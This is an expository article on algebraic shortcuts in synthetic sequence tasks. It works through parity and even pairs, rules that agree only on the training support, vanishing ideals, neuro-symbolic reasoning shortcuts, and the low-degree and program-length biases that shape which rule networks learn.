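# Algebraic shortcuts in synthetic sequence tasks

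## Synthetic sequence tasks and what they are used to measure

In a synthetic sequence task, a program generates strings of symbols, a fixed rule determines the correct answer for each string, and a neural network has to learn from examples alone to give that answer. Researchers have used such tasks since at least the early 1990s to find out what a given kind of network can compute and how fast it learns to do so. An algebraic shortcut is a rule that requires less computation than the one the designer meant the network to learn, but still gives the right answers because of some identity in the task's arithmetic.

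### The parts of a task

The *generator* is the program that produces the strings. It draws them from a *training distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible string. The *target rule* determines the correct answers, and it is the rule the designer intends the network to learn. In one of the ten tasks in *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026), for instance, the generator picks a length between five and eight, draws that many 0s and 1s independently, and adds an end marker. At the marker, the network must give the string's *parity*, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. The string 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 has four 1s, so its answer is 0.

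*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a held-out test set, which contains strings the designer keeps out of training. An accuracy figure means little without the *chance level*, the score a sensible guesser would get. For parity, the chance level is 50% when "even" and "odd" are equally common, but if nine answers in ten were "even", a network could score 90% by always answering "even".

Test strings can differ from training strings, for example in length. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, so that memorising facts about short strings would not be enough.

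### Why not use ordinary text?

In a synthetic task, the answer is known, the supply of fresh examples is practically endless, and the designer can increase one kind of difficulty without changing the others. With natural text, nobody knows exactly what rule produced a given paragraph, and a single sentence may draw on several skills at once. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) chose synthetic tasks in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* so that they could vary the length of the string and the number of possible answers separately, without involving language understanding.

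Noise can also hide differences between model designs on benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) examines language models with about 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). At that size, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and the improvements researchers hope to detect are often around 2 points. On synthetic tasks, one design can score 90% and another 5%.

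Part 4.2 of the series tests whether such gaps matter for real models. Allen-Zhu trained 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary text and found that predictions from synthetic tasks, made with networks below 100 million parameters, largely held. Some models matched transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably recover a birth year from a 500-token input. Although Allen-Zhu also designed the synthetic tasks, this is about as good a case for the method as exists. Few people will repeat it, because each of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000.

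### Transformers, recurrent networks and parity

A network processes a string as *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary, which in these tasks are usually single symbols. Language models learn by *next-token prediction*. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. A sequence task fits this format easily because its answer can be the next token.

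The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, holds a list of numbers (a vector) at each position in the string. It moves information between positions by *attention*. Each position computes weights for itself and the positions before it, which add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. Training determines how the weights are computed. One round of attention plus some separate calculation at each position makes a *layer*. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps is the number of layers, called the network's *depth*, which does not grow with the length of the string.

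A *recurrent network* reads the string in order and updates a single state vector at each token. A string of 500 tokens therefore gets 500 consecutive steps, but everything the network will need later has to fit into that vector. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, unlike a transformer, cannot go back and recompute an answer from the whole past, which pushes it towards step-by-step solutions. A transformer can also get extra steps by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, which is called *chain of thought*.

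The arithmetic is mostly arithmetic modulo $n$, where only the remainder after division by $n$ counts: $17 \bmod 5 = 2$. Parity is the case $n = 2$,

$$y = (x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_L) \bmod 2,$$

with each $x_i$ equal to 0 or 1. Modulo 2, anything added to itself is zero. That small fact will do a surprising amount of work.

Parity is the standard hard case for transformers. A machine with two states can compute it by switching state whenever it reads a 1. But flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a network that has read all but one of the bits can still only guess. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) gives another reason to study parity. It is in a sense the simplest problem that requires counting in a cycle, so a transformer that could not compute it would fail on almost every other finite-state problem of that kind.

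How well a transformer learns parity depends heavily on what it is trained on. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that write out a chain of steps reach 1.000 accuracy at every length from 8 to 256, while those trained on the final answer alone stay at 0.48 to 0.50 for lengths of 16 to 64. Training succeeds in 15 of 18 runs when there is no chain but the running parity is a training target along the way. A transformer can also learn to work without the written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that learned the parity of 16 bits out of 30 with all its steps visible. The training procedure blanked out the steps over four stages, and at the end the network still answered every validation example correctly.

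### What researchers conclude from the scores

Some studies use synthetic tasks to test whether a network can learn an algorithm, and others to measure how much data it needs. Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and treated success on the longer strings as "strong evidence that the network has learned the 'correct' algorithm". Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set from which a network learns a task reliably. When trained on parity with only the final answer as a target, single-layer recurrent networks needed far less data than six-layer transformers, which failed on all but the shortest strings.

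Researchers also use scores to rank designs. *Mamba-3* (2026) presents a recurrent design whose state can rotate. Such a state can compute parity by making half a turn at every 1 and staying still at every 0. The previous version, Mamba-2, could not rotate its state. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports parity scores of 100.0 for Mamba-3 and 3.91 for Mamba-2, on a scale where guessing scores near zero. Without rotation, Mamba-3 scores 3.03.

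Researchers are usually careful when interpreting low scores. Allen-Zhu treats failure under a fixed training budget as evidence of slow learning, a weaker conclusion than inability to learn. Delétang and colleagues note that a solution may exist even though their training did not find it. High scores need the same care, as a task from the same benchmark illustrates.

### Even pairs

The network receives a string of a's and b's and must determine whether the number of adjacent unequal pairs, *ab* or *ba*, is even. This appears harder than parity because it seems to require comparing the letters in every neighbouring pair and counting the pairs that differ.

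Now write 0 for a and 1 for b. Two neighbours $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ differ exactly when $x_i + x_{i+1}$ is 1 modulo 2, so the parity of the number of unequal pairs is the sum of these terms along the string. Every letter except the first and the last belongs to two pairs, and so it enters the sum twice:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} (x_i + x_{i+1}) = x_1 + 2(x_2 + \dots + x_{L-1}) + x_L \equiv x_1 + x_L \pmod 2.$$

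The middle letters cancel, so the number of unequal adjacent pairs is even exactly when the first and last letters are equal. A less algebraic explanation is that each change along the string switches between the two letters, so an even number of changes leads back to the starting letter.

For example, the neighbouring pairs in the string *aabba* are *aa*, *ab*, *bb* and *ba*. An even number of them, two, are unequal, and the string begins and ends with *a*.

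One rule requires reading the whole string and counting, while the other requires comparing only two letters, however long the string is. The identity holds for every string, so the two rules compute the same function and differ only in the work required. No test that checks only answers can tell them apart, even with million-letter or hand-picked strings.

The difference in work does show up when one compares tasks. In the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, where chance is 50% for both tasks, the best transformer scored 96.4% on even pairs and 52.0% on parity, while recurrent networks scored 100% on both. The transformer's parity score makes it hard to believe that it can keep count of letter changes over hundreds of symbols, as its even pairs score might suggest to someone who knew only the description of that task. Delétang and colleagues attribute its success on even pairs to comparing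 the first and last tokens, and *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) suggests, more tentatively, that the same reduction explains why certain other models do well. Both explanations are inferred from scores, though, and the recurrent networks' scores leave open which rule they use.

### How a one-layer transformer learns it

For one very small network there is a proof. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, analysed a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a linear layer, trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure of repeated small steps that reduce the error. Each combination of letter and position has its own vector $x_\ell$, at right angles to all the others. The network's output is

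$$T(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varphi_\ell \, \langle u, x_\ell \rangle,$$

where $\varphi_\ell$ is the attention weight that the last token gives to position $\ell$, and $\langle u, x_\ell \rangle$ is a *token score*, a number that the linear layer $u$ assigns to the token there. A positive output means "even". The training set contains every string up to a maximum length, each length counts equally, and all parameters start at zero.

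Strings of length one drive the start of training. They contain no pairs, so their answer is always "even", whereas the even and odd examples among longer strings at first cancel each other out. The token score of the first position therefore rises. Once it is positive, moving attention towards the first position in "even" strings and away from it in "odd" ones reduces the error. The attention layer matches each token against the last one, and even and odd strings differ in whether the first token matches the last, so the layer learns that comparison. In odd strings, the attention weight shifts to later positions, whose scores turn negative. This happens fastest at position two, because that position occurs in more of the training lengths than any later one.

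By the end of this first phase, attention puts more weight on the first position when the two ends of the string match and on the second when they don't. A linear layer that counts the first position as positive and the second as negative would now classify every string correctly. In the second phase, attention hardly changes. The linear layer keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, and turns towards the direction that separates the two kinds of string by the widest margin. Meanwhile, the error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps according to the theorem, though the paper's abstract gives the faster rate $1/t$.

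The trained network compares two letters and does not count. The proof shows this through a symmetry in how the network treats the middle of the string. Throughout training, token scores depend on position and not on the letter, and the attention a middle position receives does not depend on its letter either. Replacing any a in the middle with a b therefore does not change the output.

The proof depends on its simplifications, especially the separate vector for every position, and the accompanying experiments on even pairs use strings of up to six letters. The proof shows that a model can learn the shortcut through ordinary training without first learning to count, but it does not establish what the five-layer transformers of Delétang and colleagues were doing.

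Huang and colleagues then use the comparison to compute parity, the task of deciding whether the number of b's is even. Parity can be computed by comparing a running letter with each next letter of the string and replacing it with a if the two are equal and b if they differ, which is addition modulo 2. The network trained on even pairs already compares first and last letters, so the procedure needs no further training. It applies the network to the string, appends the answer at the end, and deletes the first letter, doing this $L-1$ times in total. With *abb*, the ends differ, so it appends b and deletes the a, leaving *bbb*. The ends now match, so the final answer is a, for even.

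A second method trains the one-layer transformer to carry out the chain itself, adding each new answer to the original string. When Huang and colleagues trained on the chain alone, the gradient vanished. They fixed this by mixing in even-pairs examples on shorter strings, and proved that training then goes through the same two phases.

So the same one-layer network needs one application for even pairs and $L-1$ for parity, even though both tasks are described as checking whether a count is even or odd. Even pairs is a mild case because its shortcut is always correct. Similar cancellations occur in sliding sums, where neighbouring answers share most of their terms, and in chains of plus and minus signs, where the order of the signs makes no difference. Sometimes the shortcut and the target rule agree only on the data that the generator happens to produce. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*,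 designed a parity task to be free of shortcuts: the answer depends on several earlier bits, and no smaller subset of those bits gives any information about it. Few tasks come with such a guarantee, and without one it is unclear what a high score measures, since a shortcut might have earned it too.

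## When two rules agree on the training data

Suppose a network reads a number $x$ between 0 and 126 and has to give the remainder of $x^{127}$ after division by 127. The target rule is a long chain of multiplications. A much cheaper rule is to repeat $x$, and it is never wrong, because 127 is prime and every prime $p$ satisfies

$$x^p \equiv x \pmod p.$$

To see why, take any $x$ other than 0. The multiples $x, 2x, \dots, (p-1)x$ leave the remainders $1, 2, \dots, p-1$ in some order, so the two lists have the same product modulo $p$. Cancelling the shared factor $(p-1)!$ gives $x^{p-1} \equiv 1$, and multiplying by $x$ gives the identity. For $x = 0$ both sides are 0.

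If the exponent is lowered to 126, the correct answer is 1 for every nonzero $x$ and 0 for $x = 0$. A network that always outputs 1 makes no mistakes if the generator never draws 0, and one mistake in 127 if the generator draws all the numbers equally often.

### Three grades of agreement

Let $f$ be the target rule and $g$ some other rule. Their *disagreement set* $D$ contains the inputs on which they give different answers, and $P(D)$ is the probability that the generator produces an input in $D$.

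*Full agreement* means that $D$ is empty. Repeating $x$ agrees fully with computing $x^{127}$, and the two rules for even pairs agree fully with each other. Since the answers never differ, a tester would have to examine the network's computation to tell the rules apart, for instance by checking whether it keeps a running count. A computation that agrees fully with the target but needs far fewer sequential steps is a *shallow equivalent*.

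Whether two rules agree on every input depends on which inputs are possible. If the even pairs task had a third letter, its two rules would disagree on the string *abc*, which has two unequal adjacent pairs, an even number, but different first and last letters.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. Two rules have *agreement on the support* when $D$ has members but the generator never produces them. For example, if the generator leaves out 0, a rule that always answers 1 agrees with $x^{126}$ on the support. A held-out test set from the same generator cannot reveal the difference, however large the set is, but testing the input 0 once can.

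A less obvious case comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*. Each term of a sequence is the sum of the three terms before it, modulo 127. From the fifth term on, the sequence also satisfies $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, which needs two earlier terms instead of three. Subtracting the second rule from the first gives

$$(q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}) - (2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}) = q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4} - q_{t-1},$$

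and this is zero because $q_{t-1}$ is itself the sum of the three terms before it. For four numbers that do not come from such a sequence, say 1, 1, 1, 1, the target rule gives 3 and the shortcut gives 1. If the four numbers are random, the two rules disagree in 126 cases out of 127. So two rules can match on all the training data from the fifth term on and still differ on over 99% of conceivable inputs.

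*Near agreement* means that $P(D)$ is small but not zero, as for $x^{126}$ when the generator can draw 0. An ordinary held-out test can expose the disagreement if the test is large enough and someone checks the errors. The recurrence is also a case of near agreement if we count the prediction of the fourth term. The shortcut would need a term from before the start of the sequence to make that prediction, so it has no answer for one of the $T-3$ predictions in a sequence of length $T$.

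The phrase "algebraic shortcut" covers more than one of these grades of agreement. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) applies it to shallow constructions that follow a finite-state system exactly, which is full agreement. Dong applies it to rules that match the target on the training distribution with a much lower *part count*, the number of earlier tokens a rule must read and combine to produce one answer. Exact shallow constructions are harmless if only the answers matter, but a rule that agrees only on the support of the training distribution may fail on inputs outside it.

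### How much a score can reveal

Take any two rules $g$ and $h$, with $D$ as their disagreement set. Outside $D$ they give the same answer, so they are right together or wrong together. Only inputs in $D$ can separate their accuracies, and therefore

$$|\mathrm{acc}(g) - \mathrm{acc}(h)| \le P(D).$$

If $h$ is the target rule, its accuracy is 1 and the bound is exact, so the accuracy of $g$ is $1 - P(D)$. If neither rule is the target, equal accuracy does not imply that the rules agree. For example, on parity with balanced answers, "always even" and "always odd" both score 50% but disagree on every string.

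If $P(D) = e$, a tester sampling from the generator needs $1/e$ draws on average to get a member of $D$. The chance of getting none in $n$ draws is $(1-e)^n$, so a 95% chance of getting at least one takes about $3/e$ draws. For $x^{126}$ with all numbers equally likely, that means 127 draws on average and 379 for the 95% chance. A test set of 100 numbers would miss the only member of $D$ 45% of the time, and a rule whose output doesn't depend on $x$ would then get a perfect score.

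The same arithmetic applies to the training set. If it has far fewer than $1/e$ examples, it probably contains none that contradicts the shortcut, and near agreement then has the same effect on the network as exact agreement. A *discriminating probe*, a test made only of items from $D$, avoids waiting for a disagreement to appear by chance, but whoever builds it has to know the shortcut.

### Vanishing functions

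A rule fits the training data exactly when it equals the target plus a function that *vanishes* on the training inputs, meaning it is zero on each of them. If $g$ fits and $f$ is the target, then $g - f$ is zero on every training input. Conversely, adding to $f$ any function that is zero on those inputs gives a rule that fits.

If two polynomials vanish on a set of points, so does their sum, and so does the product of either one with any polynomial. Even numbers behave the same way, since the sum of two is even and an even number times any whole number is even. Algebraists call a collection with these properties an *ideal*, and the polynomials that vanish on a given set of points form its *vanishing ideal*. Every member of a vanishing ideal is a combination of a few basic ones, just as every even number is a multiple of 2. Two rules that fit the same data are then equal "modulo" the ideal,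 much as 17 and 2 are equal modulo 5.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this to bits written as $+1$ (for 0) and $-1$ (for 1). The parity of several bits is then their product, which is $+1$ when the number of $-1$s is even.

Some polynomials vanish on every possible input. For bits written as $\pm 1$, $x_i^2 - 1$ is always zero, and modulo a prime $p$, so is $x^p - x$. Adding such a polynomial to a rule changes its formula but not its output, so this is another case of full agreement. When the modulus is not prime, a polynomial that always vanishes can have a lower degree than the modulus. For example, $x^3 - x = (x-1)x(x+1)$ is a product of three consecutive integers, so it is divisible by 6 and vanishes modulo 6. Adding a polynomial that vanishes on the training inputs but not everywhere produces a shortcut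 that fails on some other inputs.

Let the target be the parity of two bits, $x_0x_1$, and suppose that the generator never produces $(-1,-1)$. At least one of the bits is then $+1$, so $(1-x_0)(1-x_1) = 0$ on every training input. Multiplying out gives

$$x_0x_1 = x_0 + x_1 - 1.$$

| $(x_0, x_1)$ | In training? | $x_0x_1$ | $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1,+1)$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $(+1,-1)$ | yes | −1 | −1 |
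| $(-1,+1)$ | yes | −1 | −1 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | no | 1 | −3 |

At the missing point, the sum gives −3, which is not a possible answer, and its sign gives −1, which is wrong. Other rules also fit the training data. Adding $c\,(1-x_0)(1-x_1)$ to the target leaves it unchanged on that data but adds $4c$ at the missing point, so a suitable $c$ gives any value we want there.

The same identity holds for longer strings if the generator allows at most one $-1$ per string, with the product of $d$ bits equal to their sum minus $(d-1)$. With three bits, two $-1$s break it, because the product is 1 but the sum formula gives $-3$. Abbe and colleagues prove more generally that if no training string has more than $r$ bits equal to $-1$, exactly one polynomial whose products involve at most $r$ bits fits the target on all of them. Capping the number of $-1$s in the training strings is therefore enough to create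 an alternative to parity.

In other tasks, the generator makes the bits depend on each other. Suppose $x_0x_1x_2 = 1$ in every training example. Multiplying both sides by $x_2$ gives $x_0x_1 = x_2$, so a network can copy $x_2$ instead of computing the parity of $x_0$ and $x_1$. On the inputs that the generator leaves out, $x_0x_1x_2 = -1$, so $x_0x_1 = -x_2$ and the copied bit is always wrong.

How much damage a shortcut does can also depend on how one reads the output. Abbe and colleagues consider the majority vote of three voters,

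$$\tfrac12(x_0 + x_1 + x_2 - x_0x_1x_2),$$

where the first two never both vote $-1$ in training. Substituting the identity for $x_0x_1$ gives $\tfrac12(x_0 + x_1 + 2x_2 - x_0x_2 - x_1x_2)$. If both of them do vote $-1$, the majority is $-1$ whatever the third voter does, but the substitute gives 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and −3 when $x_2 = -1$. As exact values both are wrong. If only the sign counts, the second is right, and $D$ shrinks to one ballot out of eight.

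A designer can look for such identities before training. Any set of bit strings has a finite list of polynomials that are all zero on exactly those strings, and Abbe and colleagues point to known algorithms for finding such a list. The list shows which identities the generator adds, but not which of them make a rule simpler.

### Memorisation, correlated features and noise

A network that *memorises* stores its training examples and has no rule for new ones. It agrees with the target on the examples it has seen but often disagrees on new examples from the same generator. Testing on new examples therefore reveals memorisation, but not a shortcut.

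A *correlated feature* gives the right answer more often than chance but is regularly wrong, even in training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) uses sequences of five integers from 0 to 19 and asks for the parity of their sum. The parity of the first integer doesn't help predict the answer if the integers are independent, since the other four are equally likely to have an even or an odd sum. The experimenters therefore made the two parities match in 50%, 70% or 90% of training examples. Even at 90%, one training example in ten contradicts the feature, whereas none contradicts a shortcut that agrees with the intended rule on the whole support.

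Much of the literature uses "shortcut" for correlated features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses synthetic data in which the intended feature predicts the label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature predicts it no more often but is easier to extract. Any cut-off between this kind of correlation and near agreement is a convention, though a rule that fails once in a million examples clearly belongs with the algebraic shortcuts and one that fails once in ten does not.

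*Noise fitting* involves wrong labels, whereas a network can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. If a fault in the generator flips 1% of the answers, the target rule no longer fits all the data, and a network that reproduces the flipped answers is fitting noise.

### Why the data do not settle the rule

All the rules that fit the training data have the same training error, so the data alone gives no basis for choosing between them. If a network or a person favours one, the preference must come from something else, such as the network's architecture or a preference for short rules.

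Even in small tasks, an enormous number of rules can fit the training data. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of two bits in a 15-bit string, and the generator never produces strings where both bits are $-1$. This leaves out a quarter of all strings, or 8,192, and a rule can answer either $1$ or $-1$ on each. So $2^{8192}$ rules fit perfectly, a number with 2,467 digits.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained two versions of a transformer on two-bit parity with one combination withheld. The standard version scored 100% on the inputs it was trained on and 0% on the others. The other version, which had a trainable mask that steered attention towards the two relevant bits, scored 100% on both. Both versions had the same training data, so the data can't explain the difference. People also favour some rules over others. *Synthesizing symbolic models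 of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the transformation. Programs that reproduce the wrong answers tend to be shorter than the intended ones, which suggests that people often settle on a simpler rule than the puzzle's author had in mind.

Finite data can determine a sequence if the candidate rules are restricted in advance. Suppose two sequences each follow a linear recurrence of order at most $k$, meaning that each term is a fixed weighted sum of at most $k$ preceding terms. If their first $2k$ terms match, all their terms match, because their difference follows a linear recurrence of order at most $2k$ and starts with $2k$ zeros. The task's designer knows that the sequences follow such recurrences, but no finite list of terms could establish this.

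So the right rule is the one the designer intends, and testing for it requires the designer's answers on inputs outside the training data. A designer who asks for a majority vote has fixed the answer to the ballot $(-1,-1,+1)$, even if no such ballot occurs in training. If nobody will ever need an answer outside the training support, it is hard to say what is wrong with the shortcut. If the two rules agree on every possible input, further answers can't distinguish them, and the designer would also have to specify intermediate results.

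### Counting the alternatives

For one family of tasks, the unintended solutions are few enough to count. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network translates an input, such as a picture, into named concepts, and a fixed program computes the answer from them. Usually only the final answers serve as training targets. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong translation that still leads to the right answers.

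Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the translations that fit. Let $C_y$ be the set of concept combinations whose answer is $y$, and suppose that all combinations occur in training and that the network can learn any translation. Each combination in $C_y$ may then turn into any member of $C_y$, independently of the rest, which gives

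$$\prod_y |C_y|^{|C_y|}$$

translations, of which one is the intended one. For the parity of two bits, each answer has two combinations, so there are $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ translations and 15 of them are shortcuts. For three bits there are $4^4 \cdot 4^4 = 65{,}536$.

These numbers fall sharply if the network has to translate every bit separately and in the same way. It cannot map 0 and 1 to the same value, because the answer would then never change, so it must either keep every bit or flip every bit. With two bits, flipping both leaves the parity unchanged, so one shortcut survives. With three bits, flipping them all changes the parity, so the restriction leaves only the intended translation and removes 65,535 alternatives that no amount of data could have removed.

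The shortcut count includes only translations that always turn the same concepts into the same output, and it assumes that the input determines the concepts. It doesn't measure how likely training is to find a shortcut. Within those limits, the count is practical to compute, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a tool for it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, so even training on every possible scene would not expose the mistake. If the network is then reused in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road. The correct and mistaken translations give the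 same answers on the original task, and their answers differ only when a new task uses the concepts in another way.

A few more labels are sometimes enough to rule out the unintended rules. In another of their examples, a network learns from only the sums of two pairs of handwritten digits: 4 and 5 make 9, and 3 and 2 make 5. If it translates each digit separately, ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 translations fit, and only one is intended. If the network must also give the products, 20 and 6, only four translations fit, because each pair can only keep its digits or swap them. Adding a third pair, 4 and 2, with the sum 6 rules out every swap and leaves the intended translation.

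## What makes a rule cheaper, and when training finds it

Extra labels can rule out some unintended rules, and training tends to end at a cheap rule among those that remain. How much that explains depends on what "cheap" means, and researchers use at least four measures that sometimes rank rules differently.

### Four measures of cost

*Part count* is the number of earlier tokens that a rule combines. It is 2 for comparing the ends of a string and equals the string's length for parity.

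When bits are written as $\pm 1$, every function of them can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct bits, each with a coefficient. The function's *polynomial degree* is the number of bits in the largest product in that sum. The majority vote of three bits, $\tfrac12(x_0 + x_1 + x_2 - x_0x_1x_2)$, has degree 3. The *degree profile* is a finer measure that adds up the squared coefficients for each product size. For the majority vote, the totals are 1/4 for products of three bits, 0 for pairs and 3/4 for single bits. Of two functions, the one with the smaller total at the largest product size has the lower profile, and a tie is settled at the next size down.

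The *number of sequential steps* counts the operations that must run one after another. The parity of 64 bits takes 63 steps if a rule adds the bits one at a time, but six if it adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Part count and degree are 64 in both cases.

*Program length* depends on the programming language. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses RASP-L, a small language in which each line translates into at most one transformer layer. A program can apply the same function to every token, or it can select earlier positions that meet a condition and take the mean, minimum or maximum of the values there, much as attention does. It can't use loops or branches. It can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the string, because a transformer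 that learns such arithmetic on short strings probably can't apply it to longer ones.

The AND of 20 bits (now written as 0 and 1) shows how the measures can disagree. It is 1 only if every bit is 1. If the last five bits are always 1 in training, a rule can ignore them and still fit the data as well as the target does.

| Measure | AND of all 20 bits | AND of the first 15 bits | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
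| Part count | 20 | 15 | first 15 |
| Degree | 20 | 15 | first 15 |
| Sequential steps | one attention layer | one attention layer | neither |
| RASP-L program | one line | the same search, plus a limit on positions | all 20 |

A one-line program can search the whole string for a 0. Searching only part of the string takes an extra condition, so that rule is more complicated to write for a transformer, even though it looks like a shortcut when measured by part count or degree.

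### Hiding part of the inputs

Degree has the most developed theory. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on all the 15-bit strings outside a hidden region, which removes any doubt about whether the sample was large enough. They then computed the coefficients of the function that each network had learned, averaging over ten runs. There were three main targets:

| Target | Hidden strings | Lowest-degree rule that fits |
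|---|---|---|
| $x_0x_1 - 1.25x_1x_2 + 1.5x_2x_0$ | those with $x_0x_1x_2 = -1$ | $x_2 - 1.25x_0 + 1.5x_1$ |
| $x_0x_1$ | those with $x_0 = x_1 = -1$ | $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ |
| the sum of all 15 products of three neighbours, with the bits in a circle | those with $x_0 = x_1 = x_2 = -1$ | the same sum, with $x_0x_1x_2$ replaced by terms of degree 2 or less |

A transformer *encoder*, in which each position can attend to positions on both sides, learned something very close to the lowest-degree rule in all three cases. The circular target is a good test because rotating the circle leaves the target unchanged but changes the substitute. A network that favoured symmetry over low degree would have learned the target. Two other designs, a plain network with four hidden layers and a very wide two-layer network, learned mixtures that included part of the high-degree term.

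The main theorem concerns a simpler model with random features,

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1h_1(x) + \dots + a_Nh_N(x)}{\sqrt N}, \qquad h_i(x) = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each of the $N$ units takes a random weighted sum of the $d$ bits, adds a random constant and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. Training changes only the output weights $a_i$. Because they start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error finds the weights with the smallest norm $\|a\|$ among those that fit the data. Abbe and colleagues proved that this solution approaches the lowest-profile rule as first $N$ and then $d$ go to infinity.

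The proof requires the target and the hidden region to involve a fixed number of bits while $d$ grows. It also requires $\sigma$ to produce products of every size up to that number, with the squared strength of a $k$-bit product in a random unit shrinking no faster than $d^{-k}$. Larger products are weaker in the units, so a network needs larger output weights to build them. For a product of $k$ bits, $\|a\|^2$ must be at least of order $d^k$. Each extra bit multiplies this minimum by roughly $d$, so the network with the smallest weights that fit the data uses smaller products instead of large ones whenever they suffice. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, single bits and pairs are equally weak in the units, so there is no preference between them.

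Abbe and colleagues also proved a version of this result for some networks without nonlinear units, in the case where one bit is always 1 in training. If the starting weights are small enough, these networks learn that bit's contribution as a constant term and almost ignore the bit itself.

The theory gives one explanation of why networks trained on parity fail on longer inputs. Here, a string's "length" is the number of $-1$s it contains. If training strings have length at most $r$, the lowest-degree rule that fits a $k$-bit parity has a mean squared error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$ on all strings. For $k = 15$ and $r = 6$, this bound is about nine million, whereas answering $-1$ instead of $1$ gives a squared error of only 4. The rule's outputs on long strings therefore fall far outside the range from $-1$ to $1$. In experiments with the plain network, the coefficient of the full parity shrank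 as the training strings got shorter.

### Where the lowest degree loses

The preference for low degree is weaker in some *causal* transformers. In these transformers, which are the usual kind, no position attends to later ones. Abbe and colleagues trained them on the product of two bits, one of which was always 1, so copying the other bit was enough. Without position information in the input, the product had a weight of 0.55 in the learned function when the two bits came first in the string and the first of them was fixed. The weight was 0.47 in one other arrangement and at most 0.15 in the remaining six. With position information, it never exceeded 0.17. The theory doesn't explain why the arrangement matters.

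Inputs that are not bits cause more trouble. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, let each of 15 inputs be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. The target was $x_1x_2$, and at least one of the two was always 1 in training, so $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ again fits. A transformer instead converged to a function very close to

$$\tfrac12\,(1+x_1)(1+x_2)\,\bigl[1 + (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\bigr] - 1,$$

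which has degree 4. Checking the nine possible pairs of inputs shows that this formula is just the smaller of the two numbers. As a polynomial it is much more complicated than the linear rule, but "take the minimum" is a short instruction, and RASP-L has an operation for it. That is an explanation after the fact, though. The minimum also fits the two-bit task above, and there the transformer learned something close to the linear rule.

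The preference does hold for random features in two further settings, when the random weights are very small and when the inputs are roots of unity (evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane). Multiplying roots of unity adds their angles, so they are a natural way to represent addition modulo $n$.

Zhou and colleagues ran the AND-of-20-bits task as a direct test of degree against program length. Half of the training strings were all 1s, and the others had a single 0 somewhere in the first 15 positions. In the test strings, the 0 was in one of the last five positions. For this training set there is an even lower-degree rule than the AND of 15 bits:

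$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{15} - 14.$$

The rule has degree 1 and gives 1 for the string of 1s and 0 if one of the first 15 bits is 0. It ignores the last five bits, so it is wrong on every test string that contains a 0. The transformer scored 100%, as we would expect if it had learned to search the whole string for a 0. A plain network did not behave this way.

Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case, because every bit in the string matters to the target. They found something similar with the parity of four bits, one of them fixed. A transformer almost recovered the target when the string contained only those four bits, but learned the low-degree rule instead when they added a few irrelevant bits. The reply is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues also used a causal transformer, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the missing irrelevant bits.

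Program length fits a wider range of results. Zhou and colleagues found short RASP-L programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. On all four tasks, transformers handled longer strings than they had trained on. The researchers found no simple program for addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers failed on longer strings in these tasks. But there is probably no practical way to find the shortest program that fits a training set. Researchers can compare known programs, but a shorter one may exist.

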